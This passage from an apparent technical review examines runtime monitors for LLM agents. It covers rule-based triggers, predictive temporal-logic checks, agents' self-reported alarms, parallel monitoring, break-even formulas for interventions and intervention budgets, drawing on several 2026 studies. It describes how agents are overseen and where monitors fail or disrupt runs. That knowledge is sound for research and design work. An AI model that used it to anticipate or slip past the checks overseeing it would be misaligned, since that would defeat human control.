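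Fewer interventions didn't always lower the cost. LivePlan cost more than the five-step adviser for two of the three models, even though its adviser accounted for only $0.01 to $0.06 per task. Liu and colleagues attribute the extra cost to longer successful runs. That explanation fits DeepSeek-V3, whose average run grew from 16 steps without a monitor to 30 with LivePlan, partly because LivePlan stopped it from submitting untested repairs. It fits Gemini 2.5 Flash less well, whose runs shrank from 75 steps to 47 while their cost rose.

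A rule can also target waste instead of failure. SupervisorAgent, the monitor from *Stop Wasting Your Tokens*, calls its model when it detects an error, a loop or an overlong result. The trigger for overlong results may explain part of its 29.68% token saving on GAIA.

### Failures that set off no rule

Wang and colleagues object to LivePlan mainly because its rules miss mistakes that leave no suspicious pattern of actions, as happened in 35 of its 152 failed runs.

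The rules also fire in many runs that need no help. With MiniMax-M2.5, LivePlan intervened in 83.3% of runs, although the agent solved 52.5% of tasks on its own. So at least a third of all runs received help with a task the agent could solve unaided, though LivePlan caused few of these runs to fail. In practice, the rules do more to time interventions than to identify the runs that need them.

The two research groups disagree on whether rules or a fixed interval work better. In Wang and colleagues' tests on mini-swe-agent, an adviser called every 5 steps repaired 34.00% of faults, while LivePlan repaired 26.67%. On Moatless, LivePlan did better than every fixed interval they tried. They partly attribute this difference to the agents' tools. Moatless chooses from 11 tools with clearly defined functions, so a program can easily tell whether it is searching, editing or testing. Mini-swe-agent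 writes free-form shell commands, and a single command can do several of these things. Rule-based triggers are therefore more likely to suit agents with a small, well-defined set of tools, and someone has to adapt the rules to each new agent.

### Looking a few steps ahead

A rule that fires after a violation is too late if the violation can't be undone. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) presents TRAC, a monitor that tries to predict violations. It enforces rules about the order and timing of events, such as "deliver package 2 before package 1". One rule for a cooking game forbids the agent from picking up the knife unless it cuts something within the next four steps.

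TRAC states each rule in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". After each step, a labelling function, which can be a language model, records which relevant facts are true, and a program rewrites the rule to state only what remains to be satisfied. "Eventually pick up the package and later put it down" becomes "eventually put it down" once the agent has picked it up. If the rewritten rule is a contradiction, the agent has broken the rule.

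The predictive version has the agent's model write out several possible continuations, each three steps long in the experiments. The estimated risk is the share of continuations that break a rule:

risk = (continuations with a violation) / (continuations sampled).

If the risk reaches a set threshold, the monitor intervenes before the real step takes effect. Suppose the agent picked up the knife one step ago, has cut nothing, and has three steps left before the deadline. A monitor that looks three steps ahead can already estimate whether the agent is likely to miss it.

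Alamdari and colleagues tested three responses to a predicted violation. The monitor could sample five alternative actions and take the one with the fewest predicted violations, remind the agent of the rule, or hand the step to a copy of the model instructed only to obey the rules. They ran each version 40 times in a delivery-planning task, the cooking game and a science game. For every combination of model and environment, at least one of the three responses reduced violations without a significant loss in task performance. They compared these versions only with an agent without a monitor. A monitor that reacts only to the current step might have done as well, so the experiment doesn't show how much the prediction adds.

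Prediction also takes a lot of compute. With ten continuations of three steps each, the model generates 30 hypothetical steps for every real one. It generates them without new results from its environment, so the forecast is least reliable when the next action depends on what a tool returns.

TRAC uses language models to label events and a program to track the rule, which is useful even without prediction. Alamdari and colleagues gave language models records of events and asked whether one event eventually followed another. Smaller models began to fail when the two events were about ten steps apart and ended up close to guessing. The strongest models handled this simple rule but did worse on complex ones. A language model that reads the trajectory every few steps may therefore miss a violation that involves events far apart, whereas a program that tracks the rule will catch it, provided the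 labels are right. In the delivery task, the labelling models were right only 77% to 79% of the time.

### Alarms raised by the agent

The agent could also call for help itself, so a separate monitor wouldn't have to read the trajectory. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents know when they are unlikely to finish within a limit on tokens or other resources. They recorded complete runs, then replayed them to the same model one turn at a time. After each turn, the model had to estimate a range for the resources it still needed or declare the task impossible. The tasks included box-pushing puzzles, search questions, software faults and a simulated warehouse.

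All five models were too optimistic: in all four environments, they underestimated how much more they would need more often than they overestimated it. In runs that went on to fail, the models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and they typically didn't predict failure until the last fifth. On the search questions, three of the five models never correctly identified a failing run. Models that completed more tasks were only slightly better at predicting failure (a correlation of about 0.35).

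Even so, stopping a run when the model declared the task impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Stopping in the last fifth of a run saves few tokens, so the larger savings must come from runs where the declaration came much earlier than usual.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the agent fails. If every run uses a million tokens and the agent succeeds 60% of the time, each success takes an average of 1.67 million tokens. In the least favourable combination, which saves 28% of the tokens in failed runs and lowers the success rate by 4.2 percentage points, the average falls to 1.59 million. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, the same combination raises the average from 1.11 to 1.13 million, because there are few failed runs to save tokens on.

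Training may improve these alarms. After training on examples, a small model's accuracy in judging feasibility rose from 25.5% to about 90%. Its estimates of the remaining need improved less, and even after further training by reinforcement learning, its ranges contained the true figure only 47% of the time. Lin, Wang and colleagues used replays because asking an agent for estimates during a live run uses tokens and would distort the measurement, so it is still unknown how the alarms perform in live runs. The misunderstanding that causes an agent to fail may also make it confident, so its own alarm is a poor substitute for an outside check.

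### Checking while the agent keeps working

The triggers above determine when a check starts, but the agent may still have to wait for it to finish. LivePlan's adviser had an average delay of 6 to 40 seconds, depending on the models and tasks. Wink, a monitor at Meta (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, *Wink*, 2026), avoids the wait by running alongside the agent. After each action, the software around the agent looks for a finished check. If the check has found a problem, the software adds guidance, hidden from the user, to the agent's context.

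The formula for a fixed interval shows when checking in parallel is better than pausing the agent. If advice arrives *d* steps late, each error lasts *d* steps longer, which adds *r* × *h* × *d* to the cost per step. Pausing adds *w*/*k*, where *w* is the cost of waiting for one check. In the earlier example, where *r* = 0.02, *h* = 4 and *k* = 5, a two-step delay adds 0.16 units per step, so pausing is better if each wait costs less than 0.8 units. A parallel check also can't reliably stop a harmful action before it runs, so it is unsuitable for irreversible actions.

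Liu and colleagues describe Wink as checking at every step, while Wang and colleagues describe a fixed interval of several steps. Nanda and colleagues themselves specify a fixed interval of *k* steps, with *k* set to 5 in one experiment, but they give no value for their main production trial.

That trial lasted 15 days and split live traffic evenly between sessions with and without Wink. It is rare evidence from real work, and the effects were small:

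| Measure | Change with Wink | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tool calls that failed | −4.2% | 0.0096 |
| Tokens per session | −5.3% | 0.003 |
| Engineers' interventions per session | −4.2% | 0.014 |
| Agent's running time per session | −4.3% | 0.073 |

The first three changes are statistically significant. They are small partly because most runs had nothing to correct. In an earlier sample of about 43,000 runs, Nanda and colleagues' classifiers found misbehaviour in 29%. If the token saving came entirely from such runs, and they were of average length, the saving in each would be about 18%. The trial supports a claim about efficiency but not about success, because it didn't measure whether the agents' code was correct.

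In the experiment with five-step checks, Wink found misbehaviour at 18.61% of checks when it only observed and at 15.14% when it also gave guidance. Nanda and colleagues report the difference as highly significant, but their test treats every check as independent. The roughly 8,000 checks came from only 1,470 runs, and an agent stuck in a loop at one check may well still be stuck at the next, so the real uncertainty is larger.

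They also report that agents recovered in 90.93% of runs with a single intervention and in 79.07% of runs with several. A language model judged an agent to have recovered if the misbehaviour stopped and the agent made progress over the next 15 steps, so a recovered agent could still fail the task. The higher figure is partly circular, because a run whose problem persists is likely to receive a second intervention and no longer count as a single-intervention run. Some agents would also have recovered without help. Nanda and colleagues saw cases where guidance arrived after the agent had already corrected itself.

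### The advantage of a stronger monitor

In Wang and colleagues' main experiment, GPT-5.2 supervised agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model. Liu and colleagues also gave each agent a stronger adviser, arguing that an equally capable one could only tell the agent what it could work out for itself. Part of the gain in both studies may therefore come from a better model helping to solve the task, regardless of when it helps.

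Cadence's results with different agents fit this explanation. With GPT-5.2 as the monitor and mini-swe-agent as the agent, success rose from 17.00% to 42.33% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37.67% to 52.67% on Qwen3-Coder, and from 48.33% to 53.00% on GPT-5-mini. The last gain is only 14 faults, some of which could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues attribute its small size partly to GPT-5-mini's shorter runs, which left room for only 3.2 checks on average. A narrower gap in ability between agent and monitor would also shrink the gain, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes. Running GPT-5.2 alone on the same faults would help separate them, as would having each agent's own model supervise it, but neither study includes these tests.

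The monitors with stock advice show roughly what good timing achieves without a stronger model. They added 7.00 points on mini-swe-agent and 1.67 on Moatless, compared with 25.33 and 15.67 for Cadence. In Liu and colleagues' tests on SWE-bench Pro, stock advice added between 1.67 and 5.77 points. Access to a stronger model is not enough by itself either. Liu and colleagues also tested SAGE, in which the strong model reads a completed run and writes a new plan for a second attempt. With the same advising models as LivePlan, SAGE lowered success for two of the three agents, partly because those two followed detailed plans that were wrong.

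## When an intervention helps and when it does harm

SAGE's losses showed that intervention can do more harm than good. Intervening rescues some runs that would have failed and spoils others that would have succeeded, so it helps overall only if it rescues more runs than it spoils.

### The break-even failure rate

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, work out this balance by running an agent on the same tasks with and without a monitor and comparing the results:

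| | Fails with the monitor | Succeeds with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Fails without it | no change | recovery |
| Succeeds without it | disruption | no change |

Let *p* be the agent's failure rate without the monitor, *r* the recovery rate and *d* the disruption rate. The monitor rescues a share *p* × *r* of all runs and spoils a share (1 − *p*) × *d*, so

change in success rate = *p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*.

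This is positive only if *p* is greater than *d*/(*r* + *d*), the break-even failure rate. If the disruption and recovery rates are equal, the agent must fail more than half the time for the monitor to help. If the disruption rate is twice the recovery rate, the agent must fail more than two thirds of the time.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring these rates in a small pilot before using a monitor. In their own pilot, an agent running the small model Qwen-3-8B attempted 50 household tasks from ALFWorld. The recovery rate was about 12% and the disruption rate about 56%, so the break-even failure rate was 0.56/0.68, or 82%. The agent's failure rate was slightly above that, at 89%, so the formula gives a gain of 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 percentage points.

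The formula matches the pilot's measured gain from rollback, 4.7 points, but it always matches the runs that supplied its rates. Applying those rates to a larger set of tasks is a better test. The agent failed 94% of all 202 ALFWorld tasks, and the pilot's rates would imply a gain of about 8 points. The version of rollback that Vasudev and colleagues used for the pilot did improve results on the full set, but by only 1.1 points.

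One reason is that an agent that nearly always fails has few successes to disrupt. If the pilot ran each task three times, the agent succeeded about 16 times. The 95% confidence interval for the disruption rate would then run from about 33% to 77%, so the break-even rate could be anywhere from 73% to 87%, before allowing for uncertainty in the recovery rate.

### An accurate forecaster that made agents worse

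The monitor in this study was a critic, a small language model trained to predict whether a run would fail. On runs from HotPotQA and GAIA, its AUROC was 0.94, which means it had a 94% chance of giving a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

The system intervened whenever the critic's estimated chance of failure was above 60%, up to three times per run. It either rolled back the latest action and let the agent try again, or kept the action and warned the agent that it was likely to fail. Vasudev and colleagues tested both interventions with the critic's raw scores and with scores calibrated to better match actual failure rates, making four versions for each agent and benchmark.

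| Benchmark | Agent's language model | Success without the critic | Success with the critic (lowest and highest of four versions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7%, 54.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7%, 70.3% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7%, 38.5% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9%, 14.5% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3%, 31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2%, 16.7% |
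| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9%, 8.6% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4%, 15.8% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3%, 16.6% |

No version raised success on HotPotQA or GAIA. MiniMax-M2.1 lost at least 25 points on HotPotQA and at least 30 on GAIA. On ALFWorld, the best version raised success by 0.5 to 2.8 points, depending on the agent, and three of the twelve combinations lowered it slightly. The largest gain had a p-value of 0.014, but the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 4 points or more, and Vasudev and colleagues treat the result as directional evidence.

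A high failure rate does not guarantee that intervening will help. Qwen-3-8B failed 81% of GAIA tasks, yet all four versions of the intervention lowered its performance. GAIA contributed only 30 tasks, so the loss could be chance, but the results show no sign of the gain we would expect if interventions always helped on hard tasks. Recovery and disruption rates can differ between benchmarks as well as between agents.

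The critic's forecasts also did little to improve the timing of interventions. In one test with Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA, the success rate was 57% with no intervention, 51% with interventions timed by the critic, and 49% with equally frequent interventions at random steps. Using a critic more than 20 times larger didn't improve the forecasts.

For MiniMax-M2.1, much of the loss came from runs that never produced an answer. Their share on HotPotQA rose from 3.3% to 46.1%. With raw scores, the critic intervened about as often with GLM-4.7 (2.50 times per task) as with MiniMax-M2.1 (2.78 times), yet GLM-4.7 lost at most 3 points on HotPotQA. Frequent interventions alone therefore can't explain MiniMax-M2.1's loss, and the two models must have reacted differently to them.

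An intervention can stop an agent from giving a correct answer it already has. In one run with Qwen-3-8B, the agent was asked which star of the television series *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, and it had the correct answer immediately. The critic's intervention led it to start a search, which triggered more interventions until the agent ran out of steps without answering.

Vasudev and colleagues found that all the disruptions they analysed were in runs where the unmonitored agent had succeeded within its first two steps, so they advise against intervening that early. Waiting much longer may not help either. When they allowed only late interventions on ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B succeeded 4.3% of the time with rollback and 5.8% with warnings, no better than without the critic.

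### The ceiling under perfect prediction

If the critic intervened only in runs that would otherwise fail, disruption would be zero and the gain would be *p* × *r*. Vasudev and colleagues estimated this maximum gain for calibrated rollback on HotPotQA. It includes the recoveries but not the disruptions, so comparing it with the actual result gives the recovery and disruption rates.

| Agent's language model | Actual success with rollback | Ceiling | Recovery rate | Disruption rate | Break-even failure rate | Actual failure rate |
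|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 54.7% | 64.7% | 18% | 18% | 49% | 43% |
| GLM-4.7 | 68.7% | 75.0% | 16% | 9% | 36% | 30% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 38.5% | 68.0% | 11% | 46% | 81% | 36% |

All three agents failed less often than the break-even rate. Even with perfect forecasts, rollback would have gained only 4 to 8 points, because it rescued fewer than one in five failed runs. An intervention that gave the agent useful information could have a higher maximum gain than this rollback.

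These rates come from the success figures because the study's separate counts of recoveries and disruptions don't match those figures. For MiniMax-M2.1, the counts are 61 recoveries and 62 disruptions across HotPotQA and GAIA, which would leave its success rate almost unchanged.

Some of the apparent recoveries and disruptions are also due to luck, for the same reason as in Wang and colleagues' preliminary study. Vasudev and colleagues estimated that at least one of two complete runs with Qwen-3-8B would succeed on 68.0% of HotPotQA tasks, 11 points more than a single run. A second run therefore succeeds on about 26% of the tasks that the first fails, and by symmetry it fails on about 19% of those the first solves. The critic's disruption rate for this agent was similar, at 18%.

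GLM-4.7 shows the same pattern, with a disruption rate of 9% compared with about 10% from a rerun. For MiniMax-M2.1, the figures are 46% and 17%, so the monitor caused most of the harm to that agent. Vasudev and colleagues matched the random seeds of their paired runs, which may make chance changes rarer than between two independent runs. Repeating the unmonitored runs with the same seeds would show whether it does. Chance changes don't bias the net change in success, but they can make both rates look larger than the monitor's actual effects.

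### Why the risk of failure is the wrong trigger

The break-even formula also applies to a single run, with *p*, *r* and *d* as probabilities for that run. A failure forecast estimates only *p*. Intervening whenever *p* exceeds the break-even rate would be the best policy if *r* and *d* were the same for every run, but some failing runs need only a small correction and others can't be rescued.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, propose basing the decision to intervene on what the intervention would change. The intervention value, which they call the intervention's advantage, is the expected result of intervening minus the expected result of letting the agent continue, with costs included. If the only choices are to continue or intervene, the overseer should intervene when this value is positive. If quitting is also possible, the overseer should compare all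 three expected results.

In the ALFWorld experiments, a success was worth 1 and a failure −1, with deductions of 0.05 for a handoff and 0.01 for each step. Quitting was worth 0. Suppose two agents would both fail after ten more steps, for a result of −1.10. A perfect failure forecast would give both runs the same score, but an intervention would help only one of them. In the first run, an expert could finish the task in ten steps, for a result of 0.85, so the intervention value is 1.95. In the second, the agent has made the task impossible, so the expert would also fail after ten steps, for a result of −1.15. The intervention value is −0.05, and quitting is best.

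Ordinary records can't show the intervention value, because each contains the result of only one choice. Zhang and colleagues replayed each recorded run up to a chosen point and checked that every step matched the original. From there, they let the agent continue in one copy and handed the task to ALFWorld's built-in expert planner in another. They trained monitors on these results. Given the run so far, a monitor had to choose whether to continue, hand off or quit. The agents ran on two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

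They scored each monitor by its regret, the average gap between the result of its choice and that of the best choice. Zero is perfect. The monitors received the same information, used the same learning method and, except for the last one in the table, applied the same type of decision rule. The difference was what they had learned to predict:

| Prediction | Regret |
|---|---|
| whether the agent would fail if it continued | 0.513 |
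| the result of continuing | 0.451 |
| the intervention value | 0.152 |
| whether the expert would succeed | 0.124 |
| the result of intervening | 0.094 |
| both results, compared with each other | 0.069 |

Changing only the training target, from failure to the result of intervening, cut regret from 0.513 to 0.094. A better estimate of how badly the agent would do on its own made little difference. The intervention value, which is the difference between the expert's result and the agent's, was a slightly worse target than the result of intervening. This was because quitting was an option, and a large difference can mean either that the expert would succeed or only that the expert would fail less badly than the agent.

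A second set of replays, with decision points spread across each run, gave a similar result. Regret fell from 0.295 to 0.098. In that set, a monitor that acted on failure forecasts did no better than one that intervened every time.

The size of the improvement depends partly on having a very capable expert. When Zhang and colleagues cut the expert off after two steps, the monitor trained on the result of intervening had higher regret than the one trained on failure (0.316 against 0.232). Predicting both results still worked best, with a regret of 0.106. The advantage over failure forecasts also held in a live test where a stronger language model replaced the expert.

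The method requires an environment that the overseer can reset, such as a household simulation. A company's payment system can't be reset in this way. Running both alternatives also took about twice as long as running only the continuation. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept 92% of the gain with a quarter of the extra replays by choosing the cases where the monitor was least certain.

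### Why recalibration can't repair the trigger

Recalibrating a poor trigger can make its probabilities more accurate, but as long as the scores stay in the same order, any group of runs that a threshold can pick out afterwards could have been picked out before with a different threshold. Suppose a critic gives two runs a score of 0.82 and recalibration lowers both to 0.70. The new score may be a better estimate of the risk, but a threshold will still treat the two runs alike.

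This overlap was large in Zhang and colleagues' data. When the predicted chance of failure was above 70%, the best choice was to intervene in 46% of cases and to quit in 48%. They also recalibrated the agents' own confidence scores, which cut the average calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006, but regret stayed at 0.318 even after they chose the best thresholds again.

Even when the threshold is fixed, recalibration can change how often the critic intervenes. In Vasudev and colleagues' experiment, which used a 60% threshold, recalibration cut interventions with GLM-4.7 by 71%, but it gave the critic no information about which runs an intervention could help.

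Zhang and colleagues found much smaller gains on other benchmarks. The next table compares a monitor that acts on a failure forecast with one that estimates the result of each choice. Regret is comparable only within a row.

| Benchmark | Intervention | Regret with a failure forecast | Regret with estimated results |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | expert takes over | 0.506 | 0.110 |
| ScienceWorld (simulated science tasks) | expert takes three steps | 0.245 | 0.169 |
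| GSM8K (school mathematics) | same model answers again, with a tool | 0.423 | 0.394 |
| HotPotQA | same model answers again, with a tool | 0.436 | 0.417 |

The HotPotQA difference could be due to chance. On the last two benchmarks, the intervention was a second attempt by the same model, which leaves less to gain from choosing the right moment. To test this explanation, Zhang and colleagues replaced the second attempt with one that always gave the correct answer. The gain rose from 0.028 to 0.127 on GSM8K, but only from 0.043 to 0.052 on HotPotQA. A weak intervention therefore seems to explain the small gain on GSM8K. On HotPotQA, the failure forecast may already contain most of the information needed to decide whether to intervene.

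### Forecasts that measure how hard the task is

Researchers usually calculate AUROC, the forecasting score, over runs from many tasks at once. A critic can therefore score well by identifying difficult tasks, even if it does not detect whether a particular run is going wrong.

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, illustrate this with two Django faults that an agent tried to repair ten times each. It repaired one nine times and the other once. Suppose a forecaster never looks at a run and gives every attempt at the easier fault a 10% risk of failure and every attempt at the harder one a 90% risk.

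Pairing each of the ten failures with each of the ten successes gives 100 pairs. In 81 pairs, the failure is on the harder fault and the success is on the easier one, so the forecaster ranks them correctly. In 18 pairs, both runs are on the same fault, so their scores tie and each pair counts as half. The forecaster ranks the last pair wrongly. Its AUROC is therefore (81 + 9)/100, or 0.90, although its scores don't distinguish good attempts from bad ones on the same fault.

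In the large datasets that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined, more than 99.93% of the pairs of runs differed in task or model. On about 80,000 runs of a coding agent, a forecaster that used only each model's failure rate on each task reached an AUROC of 0.945. Among runs of the same task by the same model, its AUROC was exactly 0.5.

Forecasters that did use the run could at first only weakly distinguish successful attempts from failed ones. On the same coding runs, AUROC within a task was 0.52 after two turns, 0.60 after ten and 0.65 after twenty. On another dataset, with a stronger model, it stayed close to chance (0.5) for the first twenty turns. Across 17 models, failures were generally harder to predict in more capable models, which makes this a less promising way to supervise the best agents.

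Vasudev and colleagues' critic may have the same weakness. Its score of 0.94 pools 1,372 test samples from only 21 tasks. If the critic mainly recognised hard questions, it would flag them from the first step, however well the agent was doing. That could explain why the critic hardly beat random timing. This is a guess, because nobody has measured the critic's accuracy within a task.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also estimated how accurate a forecast must be before stopping bad runs early increases the number of tasks solved on a fixed token budget. In replays of one dataset, the AUROC within a task had to reach between 0.84 and 0.93, depending on the budget. Early monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55. This requirement applies to ending runs permanently. A monitor that only gives advice may manage with a weaker signal, because the agent can continue after a false alarm. Knowing which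 tasks are hard also helps an overseer decide which ones to supervise.

### Why newer monitors do better

LivePlan and Cadence raised success by much more than Vasudev and colleagues' critic did. The clearest evidence on the reason comes from *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, which counts how many runs each monitor rescued and how many it spoiled. These are the results on SWE-bench Pro:

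| Monitor | DeepSeek-V3: rescued, spoiled | Gemini 2.5 Flash: rescued, spoiled | MiniMax-M2.5: rescued, spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 19, 26 | 28, 12 | 16, 22 |
| rules with stock advice | 25, 16 | 28, 13 | 15, 15 |
| adviser every 5 steps | 35, 16 | 42, 11 | 22, 17 |
| LivePlan | 33, 2 | 38, 2 | 21, 7 |

The five-step adviser rescued slightly more runs than LivePlan with every agent. LivePlan did better overall because it spoiled far fewer.

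The unmonitored DeepSeek-V3 agent solved about 57 tasks and failed about 206, a failure rate of 78%. Based on those counts, the five-step adviser had a recovery rate of about 17% and a disruption rate of 28%, so it would help only an agent that failed more than 62% of the time. This break-even rate was 18% for LivePlan, whose recovery and disruption rates were about 16% and 4%, and 83% for SAGE. The agent therefore failed often enough for LivePlan and the adviser to help, but not often enough for SAGE to help.

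Despite the losses on HotPotQA, supervision can also be worthwhile for agents that usually succeed, provided it rarely disrupts runs that would have succeeded. On SWE-bench Verified, MiniMax-M2.5 fixed 74% of faults unaided. LivePlan rescued 28 runs that would have failed and spoiled 7 that would have succeeded.

Luck also affects these counts. Liu and colleagues ran the unmonitored agents twice, and about 44 of DeepSeek-V3's tasks succeeded both times. If one of those runs supplied the 57 successes used for comparison, about 13 of them failed in the other run, even without a monitor. Chance could then explain most of the 16 runs that the five-step adviser appears to have spoiled. LivePlan's count of 2 is lower than chance alone would produce. LivePlan may have protected some fragile successes, for example by blocking untested submissions. The count also leaves out the 6% of runs in which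 LivePlan never intervened. On the 222 tasks with the same result in both unmonitored runs, LivePlan raised the number solved from 44 to 60, so its benefit is not just luck.

LivePlan and the five-step adviser used the same advising model, so the model's strength can't explain LivePlan's lead. SAGE also used that model and did worse than both. In one case, SAGE's plan included an edit to a file that didn't exist, and the agent spent its first ten steps looking for it.

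Specific advice seems to explain much of LivePlan's lead over stock messages. With DeepSeek-V3, LivePlan rescued 8 more runs and spoiled 14 fewer than stock messages did. With all three agents, more than half of the improvement came from spoiling fewer runs. Neither the rules with stock advice nor the strong adviser on a fixed interval kept disruption this low, so LivePlan's advantage seems to come from combining the rules with the strong adviser. LivePlan can also block some actions and passes its adviser the problem that the rules detected, and either feature may contribute.

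When LivePlan spoiled a run, its advice was usually right. Liu and colleagues compared the advice with the correct repairs and found that in nearly all these cases, the agent had failed to carry it out. In one run, the adviser identified all five parts of the repair, but the agent, MiniMax-M2.5, later decided that one of its edits was wrong, undid it and submitted an incomplete repair.

Vasudev and colleagues' critic gave the agent much less information, only a warning that the action might lead to failure and a request to reconsider. They also tried a more detailed warning, written by the agent's own model. On HotPotQA, this reduced Qwen-3-8B's loss from 7.3 to 3.0 points but increased MiniMax-M2.1's from 27.3 to 39.3. More detail from an equally capable model was therefore not enough to produce a gain.

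That result fits the view that an adviser needs to know more than the agent, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to prove it. For example, HotPotQA agents often answer in their first step, while coding agents work for dozens of steps and have more time to recover from bad advice.

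## Limits on the number of interventions

Designers often limit how many times an overseer can intervene, because most overseers sometimes spoil healthy runs. A monitor that almost never does so doesn't need this protection. If each intervention has a 10% chance of spoiling a healthy run, three interventions spoil it 27% of the time and ten spoil it 65% of the time. A limit also caps the tokens the adviser uses and reduces the work the agent has to redo, which interventions often cause. When people intervene, it also limits the time they spend.

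A cap on rejections also prevents deadlock. Without one, an overseer may keep rejecting an action that the agent keeps proposing until the run reaches its step limit with nothing done. Once the cap is reached, either the overseer or the agent has to give way.

A limit on interventions does not limit how many tokens an overseer uses on checks. Once it has no interventions left, each check still uses tokens but is useless unless the overseer can at least stop the run or call somebody.

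### Four kinds of limit

The simplest intervention budget caps the number of interventions per run. A cap on consecutive blocks limits how many times in a row the overseer may reject a proposed action before it has to let one through. A cooldown sets a minimum number of steps between two interventions. A target rate fixes the average number of interventions across many runs and lets individual runs use more or fewer.

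The first three can treat the same run very differently. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm at the agent's proposed actions 10, 11, 12, 13, 30, 31 and 50:

| Limit | Alarms that lead to intervention | Alarms without intervention |
|---|---|---|
| three interventions per run | 10, 11, 12 | 13, 30, 31, 50 |
| two consecutive blocks | 10, 11, 13, 30, 31, 50 | 12 |
| cooldown of five steps | 10, 30, 50 | 11, 12, 13, 31 |

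Under the cap per run, the overseer uses all its interventions on one stretch of problems and has none left for the rest of the run. The cap on consecutive blocks barely restrains the overseer, because the count resets whenever an action goes through. The cooldown spreads the interventions out, but it prevents the overseer from intervening at actions 11 to 13, when the agent may still be having the same problems.

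A target rate works best when some runs need much more help than others. If half of all runs need four interventions and the other half need none, a cap of two per run leaves each run that needs help two interventions short, while a target average of two per run allows all four.

Robot learning had a method of this kind before language-model agents became common. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) trains a robot by letting a person take over in difficult situations and adding the person's actions to the training data. The robot asks for help when a situation is unlike those it has learned from, or when it estimates that it will probably fail the task. The person chooses how often the robot should ask, and the algorithm uses situations the robot has already encountered to set thresholds for both conditions, so that requests arrive at about that rate. The person's help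 has a lasting benefit because the robot learns from it, whereas advice to a language-model agent usually affects only the current run.

### When to spend an intervention

An overseer with a limited budget has to ask more than whether an intervention would help. It also has to ask whether the same intervention would help more later. Let *V*(*t*, *b*) be the total gain the overseer can expect from chance *t* onwards with *b* interventions left, where the gain from each is its intervention value. Intervening now is right only if

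present gain > *V*(*t* + 1, *b*) − *V*(*t* + 1, *b* − 1).

The right-hand side is what the overseer gives up later by having one intervention fewer.

In a simple example, an overseer can intervene once and has three chances to do so, each offering a gain equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. At the last chance, the overseer has no reason to save the intervention, so the threshold is 0 and the expected gain is 0.5. At the second chance, it should therefore intervene only for a gain above 0.5. It does so half the time, for an average gain of 0.75, and otherwise waits and expects 0.5. The expected gain from the second chance onward is therefore 0.625, which is the threshold at the first chance. The same calculation gives an expected gain of 0.695 for the whole run, compared with 0.5 for an overseer that always intervenes at the first chance and 0.75 for one that knows all three gains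 in advance.

The threshold falls as the run nears its end because fewer chances remain for something better to turn up. With ten chances instead of three, the threshold starts at 0.85 and is still 0.5 at the ninth. The threshold rises as the budget shrinks, because using the last intervention leaves none for a better chance later. In the three-chance example, an overseer with two interventions should use one at the first chance for any gain above 0.375. Each extra intervention adds less to the expected total than the one before, with the second adding 0.5 and the third 0.305.

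A threshold of 0 still rules out interventions that would do harm. The budget is a maximum, so interventions left over at the end of a run are not wasted.

This assumes that the overseer can judge how much it would gain by intervening now. If it can't tell a gain of 0.9 from one of 0.1, an intervention is worth 0.5 on average at any time, so waiting doesn't help. Many current monitors forecast failure, which is a poor guide to the gain, so they could not apply the rule well.

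### Early errors and fading advice

The example also assumes that later chances to intervene are as good as earlier ones. When errors spread, later chances are worse because the agent has already built on its mistake. Suppose the largest possible gain halves at each chance, from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25. The threshold at the first chance then drops from 0.625 to about 0.27, so the overseer should intervene sooner.

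*AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents some evidence that errors spread. The study used an agent on the banking tasks of τ-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers under a company's rules. In 78 failed runs, the agent got at least one required action wrong or left it out. The earliest such error was followed by 3.2 further violations on average, and 76% of these runs had more than one. Some of the later violations may have been independent mistakes, since the count includes all violations after the first error, whatever their cause.

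LivePlan, the monitor that calls an adviser when a fixed rule fires, rescued 244 runs across its two benchmarks. In all of them, the first intervention came within the first third of the run. This only weakly supports the argument for using interventions early, because *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* does not report how often the same was true of runs that LivePlan failed to rescue. The monitor's rules may fire early in most runs, whether or not it rescues them.

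An overseer can also spend too early, as when Vasudev and colleagues' critic interrupted agents that already had the right answer.

An overseer may also benefit from keeping some interventions in reserve. AgentTether writes a diagnosis of a failed run and gives it to the agent at the start of a new attempt. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tracked how long 173 such attempts went before breaking one of the diagnosis's instructions. Almost all complied at first, but only 71% had followed every instruction through step 5, and about half had through step 13. An overseer that has used all its interventions by then can't repeat the correction. LivePlan's rescued runs received 3.7 interventions on average, and three quarters received more than one. A cap of one would have changed most of these runs, though nobody knows how many needed the later interventions.

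### Limits in working systems

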